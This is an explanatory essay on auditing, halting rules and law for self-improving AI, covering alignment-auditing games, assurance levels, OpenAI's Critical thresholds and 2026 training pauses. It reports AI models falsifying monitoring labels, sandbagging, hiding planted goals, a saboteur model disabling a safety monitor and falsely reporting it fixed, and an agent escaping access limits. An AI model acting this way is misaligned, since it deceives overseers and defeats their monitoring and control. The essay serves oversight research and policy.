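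AI auditors can also be dishonest. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying labels used in AI monitoring. A person needs to check the changes that raised an alarm and a random sample of those that didn't.

Auditors can't audit a model's weights by reading edits, so if a laboratory's system trains its successor, somebody has to question or inspect the successor itself.

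### Searching a model for a planted objective

Researchers test such audits with games in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another team tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model was pursuing reward in unintended ways. People can play each game only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI auditors that can play the same game repeatedly.

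Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, a generous standard.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities during tests. Two of them were sandbagging, and the opposing team had given the other three odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms.

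The table arranges the results by access. Results from different games aren't comparable, because the games differ in difficulty.

| Game | Auditor's access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and a helper model that tries many prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and tools that read or alter internal activity | Less than the best prompting tools; 22.3% with one of them |
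| Anthropic | Chat, internal activity and training data | 13% for one agent, 42% for many together |
| Taylor and colleagues | Prompts and internal activity | 1 of 5 models |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, plus permission to train the models | 2 of 5 models |

More access did not reliably bring more success. In AuditBench, some tools gave the auditor useful evidence that it ignored or misread, and others led it to pursue problems the model didn't have. A tool meant to make models more honest caused some to report faults they didn't have. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* (2025) similarly found that prompting worked best, with smaller but consistent gains from tools that read a model's internal activity. Yet Anthropic found such tools, along with a search of the training data, essential to winning the earlier game. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* argues that these autoencoders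 suit auditing because they can reveal information that a model has but doesn't output.

How researchers planted the behaviour explains part of the disagreement. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over all tools, auditors found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training, and no tool beat plain chat on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points. A successor that picks up a bad habit from examples of earlier work is probably more like the models trained on demonstrations, though it may not have been trained to conceal the habit.

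Audits by conversation also depend on what the model discloses. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning. The more often a model stated its bias in its written reasoning, the more often an auditor without access to its internals found it, with a correlation of 0.79. A model could therefore become harder to audit if it explained less of its reasoning.

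The auditors did worst in the sandbagging game. After 160 hours of work, they had wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, in which they were allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer to the test brought every sandbagging model up to its full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. A laboratory checking whether a model exceeds a capability threshold doesn't need to know whether the model is sandbagging. It can train every model this way before the test, as Taylor and colleagues recommend. They warn that the training may work less well on models that sandbag without being made to, and that ten models across all their games are too few to estimate a detection rate.

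*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that most closely resembles the danger from AI-built successors. Researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work. When a user asked one of them to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it disabled the monitor's detection and reported that the problem was fixed. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to use them to tell the three saboteurs from two harmless models.

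The human auditor classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results. One of the harmless models also gave a plainly false report when acting as a monitor. The game was easy in one important respect, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

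### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

A skilled auditor is of little use if the audited company controls what the auditor sees and reports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors of AI companies usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

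Companies also often pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but recognise that an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is critical. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An auditor whose only clients were five AI companies paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for lead auditors to hold no shares directly in the companies they audit.

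It recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason. The company also shouldn't be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its model to pass them. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Such a rule could have helped METR when Anthropic redacted its report.

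Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine their cost estimates carefully, but the conflicts of interest they describe also occur in financial auditing.

The coding agent's company can apply the same principles on a small scale with a seventh clause:

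7. Before each renewal under clause 5, an auditor that the agent cannot alter examines every change since the last renewal, and then the total difference from the approved version. A person checks every alarm and a random sample of the other changes. The team that relies on the agent's work may not choose the auditor or edit the report.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report can mislead readers who don't know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. They estimate the costs only loosely.

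| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can't detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to the system and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to internals, sample logs and staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
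| AAL-3 | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and large undeclared training runs | Compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An audit's level determines which claims about a charter the auditor can support. AAL-1 is enough for "the released model passed its tests", but "the company has trained no undeclared successor" needs at least AAL-3, because auditors at lower levels take the company's word for it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

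They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because an audit of the best-known product can miss a riskier system used internally. An audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack.

Self-modification makes any certificate hard to keep current. The coding agent could change itself 21 times during a three-week audit, so the auditor's conclusions might apply only to a version that no longer runs. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse automatically after a material change, but they note that there is no agreed definition of "material" for AI. For an agent that changes every night, it makes more sense to certify the gate, the installer and the log, and to let the certificate lapse if any of them changes or the agent exceeds its drift limit.

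### Cost and secrecy

Even the cheapest of these audits would cost at least thirty times the coding agent's $10,000 budget, so the company will have to settle for a model as auditor and someone from another team to check the alarms. For a frontier laboratory, the fee probably matters less than the staff time and the release delay. The stronger objection about cost is that companies will buy the cheapest level of audit and advertise it as the highest. Stating the level in every report would help only if customers and regulators know what it means.

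Secrecy is a better reason to limit access. An auditor who can copy a model's weights can leak them, and auditors who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises, dividing sensitive material among them, and using software that lets them run tests without seeing everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems that were not in production.

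The paper also points out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and security testers. This comparison is weak for model weights, because a thief could run the model from a copy of them, which isn't true of a company and its accounts. It is much stronger for change records, test results and the minutes of decisions. These make up most of what an auditor needs to check whether a company followed its charter, so the risk of the weights being stolen doesn't justify withholding these records.

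## Halting rules and outside audits in company policy and law

The coding agent's charter binds a program, but a frontier laboratory's rules for its own research have to bind the laboratory, including managers who would lose money if work stopped. A company's halting rule therefore has to specify who measures the trigger, who decides to stop, and who can change the rule.

### A promise to stop competing

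OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The company defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

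OpenAI did not name anyone to estimate that chance or to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. The threshold also works badly when several laboratories are competing. If five laboratories each have a 15% chance of being first to AGI within two years, there is a 75% chance that one of them will build it in that time, but no single laboratory's chance is close to 50%.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a project. Nothing in the Charter prevented the company from dropping the promise.

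### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a halting rule for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement at that level is stronger security. A model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

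Either of two signs shows that a model is Critical. The early sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI gives four weeks as an example). This pace must also last for several months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI will have gone through about three generations before the late sign appears.

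The rule therefore depends on the early sign, which OpenAI doesn't define further. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the rule, points out that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain what more a model must do to count as superhuman.

The condition for resuming is also weak. Read literally, it lets OpenAI restart development once it has written down what adequate safeguards would be. Another part of the framework does require a Critical system to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

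OpenAI's staff run the tests. An internal group of company leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. According to the critique, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. The critique argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

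Outsiders would find a model's capability for self-improvement harder to judge than its capability in biology. The High threshold for self-improvement is based on how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, and the evidence for that is in the company's records. An evaluator would need access to those records as well as to the model.

OpenAI can also amend the rule. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the halting rule could change shortly before it first applied. A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

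The last requirement is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and a rival released a model with safeguards scoring 4, OpenAI could go down to 5. If the rival later dropped to 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. Only the requirement about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The FDA, by contrast, doesn't let a manufacturer relax its change control plan because a competitor's device is worse.

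### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI's framework has the same halting rule for cybersecurity, and a model has now reached that threshold. A dispute over the threshold began in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack didn't reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe class of vulnerability than the agents had exploited.

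On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was developing. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. In the 25 days between, OpenAI had not decided whether Astra met it.

Some work on Astra continued during that time. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that some Astra training and evaluations met its strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads were still paused. OpenAI could argue that the halting rule had not yet taken effect, or that the company had already specified the necessary safeguards. Either argument may be sound, but outsiders could not check.

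The framework already requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. The halting rule would be clearer if it also applied from the day the company can no longer rule out Critical capability. OpenAI would then sometimes halt for a model that turned out to be below the Critical threshold, but it would have less reason to delay the decision. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the promised update to the framework as future work.

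### Three pauses and what ended them

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model.

| Pause | Trigger | Did a published rule clearly require it? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra | No; it depends on whether Astra already counted as Critical | OpenAI resumed after securing its research systems and extending its monitoring |
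| OpenAI, September: 11 days without training or evaluating its most capable models | A model in training got limited access to the internet | No; the framework called for a review of the safeguards | OpenAI resumed after safety and security work |
| Anthropic, from November: at least six weeks' delay to pretraining | No incident, according to Anthropic | No | Anthropic decides in January whether its improvements are sufficient |

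Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results. In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and tested their behaviour. It said it wanted time to meet its own standards and needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

The September pause began after an incident on the 20th, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The framework requires OpenAI to review its safeguards if there is evidence that they aren't working as expected, but it doesn't require the company to stop all training of its best models, so the pause went further than the written rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say the pause has "a real competitive cost".

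Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that small-scale research continued. Anthropic will extend the delay if it finds in January that the improvements are insufficient.

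These pauses are good evidence that a laboratory can stop expensive work, but weaker evidence that written rules make it stop, because each decision rested largely on management's judgement. Managers at a laboratory with less money might have judged the same evidence differently.

Both OpenAI pauses followed a containment failure, which suggests a trigger that the company's self-improvement threshold lacks. Such a failure is often easier for a company to recognise than the point at which a model becomes a superhuman researcher. The coding agent's company could add to clause 5 that self-modification stops if any copy gets past its access limits, and resumes only after the operators have recorded the cause and tested the repair.

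### Safety cases and faster stops

OpenAI has since changed how it approves training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to IT之家, they include safety cases, which require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

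With a capability threshold, training continues unless a test finds something dangerous. A safety case can reverse this default, so that training waits until someone has made an adequate argument for continuing, supported by evidence. An expiring permission also stops the work by default.

A safety case protects the public only if the reviewer can reject it. The case must also be updated as the model changes. An argument based on tests from the first week of training may not hold in the sixth, so the laboratory needs to decide in advance which checkpoints (saved versions of the model) require new evidence. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that such measures slow releases, and a company in a hurry could easily require new evidence at fewer checkpoints.

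OpenAI has written a more complete termination condition for suspicious activity during training. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more capable investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a breach.

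OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project to shut itself down. Keeping the coding agent's stop outside its harness follows the same principle.

But the two half-hour limits allow up to an hour before anyone orders the agent to stop. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that time. For an especially dangerous action, such as connecting to an unapproved network, a laboratory could have the system stop the agent first and let staff investigate afterwards. False alarms would then interrupt research more often, and monitoring already takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the model activity it covers.

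### A wait before a model helps build its successor

The strictest proposal for self-improving systems came from an international group of AI scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed as a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities, without explicit human approval and assistance.

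How strict this rule is depends on what counts as approval. If a person must approve each change, the coding agent breaks the rule every night. If the operators' approval of the charter is enough, the agent complies as long as it stays within the charter. At a laboratory, one signature on a six-month training plan could likewise cover thousands of decisions by AI systems. A charter for such work should specify which decisions need a new signature.

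Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on risk can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) added principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

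Anthropic is trying a 14-day delay between finishing training on a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research meant to improve the next generation. During the delay, its researchers can study the model, and they can use it for security and safety work if they consider it safe to use internally.

A fixed wait slows development much more when models improve quickly than when they improve slowly. If every generation takes 28 days to build and needs help from the newest model, the company could produce 13 generations a year without a wait, about nine with a 14-day wait, and about three with a 90-day wait. If each generation took 140 days instead, the same waits would reduce the yearly number from 2.6 to 2.4 or 1.6. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the company could continue research with an older model during the wait.

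The exemption for safety work is useful but hard to police. A model that finds errors in a safety experiment might also find errors in the training code. The company can check which projects had access to the model, but the results may still help both kinds of research.

The phrase "much more capable" is also a problem because a company could train five models, each slightly better than the last, without triggering a wait. The rule needs to measure the total gain since the last wait, as clause 4 measures drift from the approved agent.

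Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. That is reasonable for a new measure whose drawbacks nobody knows, but it also lets the company end the waiting period when a competitor gets ahead.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone has to check that a company is observing its waiting period. Amodei wants frontier companies to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, an arrangement similar to bank supervision. An evaluator inside OpenAI in August could have asked which Astra runs were still active and which safeguards the company had already specified, while an auditor who arrived in October would have depended on the records.

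Evaluators with employee-like access may come to share a team's assumptions after months of working with it. They also face the same pressure as outside auditors if the company can cancel their access or edit their reports.

Under Amodei's proposed principles, a government body or licensed third party would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess risks when they began training a model or using it internally, as well as before release. One reason to start that early, given by Sarma and colleagues, is that AI research systems have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

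Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. He favors blocking models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no values for the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency.

Critics say these measures are far too mild. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that careful execution and moderate caution are enough.

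Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is also a halting rule, but its trigger is the company's own belief. Anthropic would be more credible if it named the evidence that would change its mind.

The disagreement is mainly about how long it would take to learn to control much more capable systems. A series of short delays could be enough if a few months of extra work would solve the important problems. If the work would take ten years, Anthropic's six weeks would make almost no difference, and neither would a 90-day wait unless someone extends it many times.

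### A threshold shared by competitors

OpenAI's leaders argue that a company can't easily keep pausing alone. They make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and a cautious company may lose customers to less careful competitors. On 30 November they proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, and thresholds that a company may cross only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how monitoring must improve before each threshold.

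OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so a model crosses a capability threshold when its perplexity falls below that threshold.

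With perplexity, nobody has to keep inventing harder tasks. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Pachocki's admission that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, 2^(−60). If one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their perplexities are 8 and about 5.3, although they predicted the passage equally well. Regulators could correct this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token, and by requiring every laboratory to use the same texts.

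The measure also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. This is a serious gap for self-modifying systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at coding without changing its model's weights, so the model's perplexity on any fixed text would have stayed the same. A threshold based on perplexity would also need tests of the whole agent.

OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, but InfoCom notes that the values depend on the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits. It proposes basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. An independent evaluator would have to test the monitoring too, since a company can easily overestimate how well its monitor works by counting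 only the problems the monitor caught.

### The case against imposing standards now

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that governments should not yet impose safety standards on this kind of research. He doubts that officials could design good standards and thinks their attempts would be more likely to make safety and security worse. He adds that AI progress may change what standards can achieve and what people want from them. He prefers to let laboratories handle the details for now, although he doesn't think the public should trust them blindly.

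The problem with perplexity supports part of Ball's argument, since a company could have complied with a legal limit on perplexity while greatly improving its agents in other ways. But Ball wrote before the July attack on Hugging Face, and some useful rules, such as a duty to stop training after a serious escape, don't require knowing in advance which model will be dangerous.

Ball wants outsiders to verify that companies follow their own policies. He compares the current situation to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts but providing no auditors to check them. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, people argued online about whether the company had complied with its safety policy, because no trusted institution could settle the question.

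He estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average, though he got the figure from an AI analysis of official filings and checked it only roughly. At that rate, a laboratory with $10 billion in revenue would pay up to $10 million a year. That would cover the most demanding AI audit that Brundage and colleagues priced, if auditors could carry it out.

If auditors only verify compliance, a company can pass by writing an easy rule. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed its framework without judging whether the Critical threshold was too high. The FDA avoids this problem by reviewing a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer may rely on it. Ball's doubts about officials apply to that review too, so the choice is partly between government standards that may be bad and company standards that the company has an interest in keeping low.

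### What the law requires

California's SB 53 leaves most choices to companies. According to Stanford Law School, it covers models trained with more than about 10^26 computing operations. Covered developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. They must also periodically send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Experiments in which a model improves itself or its successor can therefore matter under the law before the company releases anything.

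SB 53 gives outsiders some protection against unannounced changes to a company's framework. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law doesn't require the developer to get approval, so a company could remove a halting rule if it announced and explained the change. Ball notes that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act also lack a way to verify in advance that companies comply with their frameworks.

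OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Companies would help outsiders by marking which of their promises the law requires, because those are harder to withdraw.

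Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Halting in a safe state is valuable for an agent that might be halfway through moving customer records. But Article 14 doesn't set a threshold at which someone must stop the system, and it doesn't mention copies or successors. It also applies only to uses that the Act treats as high-risk, which don't obviously include using an agent to help a laboratory train its next model.

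### Directors and missing records

Company law may give directors a reason to care about these records even where no AI law applies. Stanford Law School's argument starts from a line of cases in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under these cases, which began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. The courts treat either failure as bad faith, so carelessness alone doesn't make a director liable.

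Under this argument, the duty covers systems that make lasting changes to how they improve, get better at changing themselves, and do so with little human control. Such a system can overwrite the history that connects a result to a decision and a responsible person, leaving managers with nothing to audit or report to the board. Directors who never asked whether anyone kept a usable log may have failed to set up the reporting that the law expects. Officers, such as a chief technology officer who approved the design, have a similar duty within their own areas.

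This could affect ordinary companies as well as laboratories. Stanford Law School suggests that a logistics firm whose routing agent rewrites its scheduling code every night might be a clearer test case than a frontier developer. The nightly coding agent is very similar to that routing agent. Its company would be in a much better position if it had the log required by clause 6, the operator's weekly review, and a regular report to the board.

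The argument has important limits, most of which its source acknowledges. Nobody has yet brought such a case. A 2019 ruling, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, held that a board must have a system for bringing "mission-critical" risks to its attention, but that case concerned food safety, and Delaware courts have not automatically extended its reasoning to software. They dismissed a claim against SolarWinds' directors over a major cyberattack because the shareholders had not pleaded specific facts showing bad faith. Courts also give boards wide discretion over which controls to use, so lacking one control, such as a permanent log, doesn't by itself make directors liable.

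A claim against directors would be strongest if they had approved a design after a specific warning that it would make the system impossible to monitor. That could discourage a cautious lawyer from putting such a warning in writing. The duty to have some reporting system reduces, but doesn't remove, the incentive to avoid written warnings, since a board can't safely avoid all knowledge of a major risk.

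Shareholders usually bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company. If a self-modifying agent damaged an outsider's systems, the outsider would need a different claim, and the same missing records could make that claim harder to prove.
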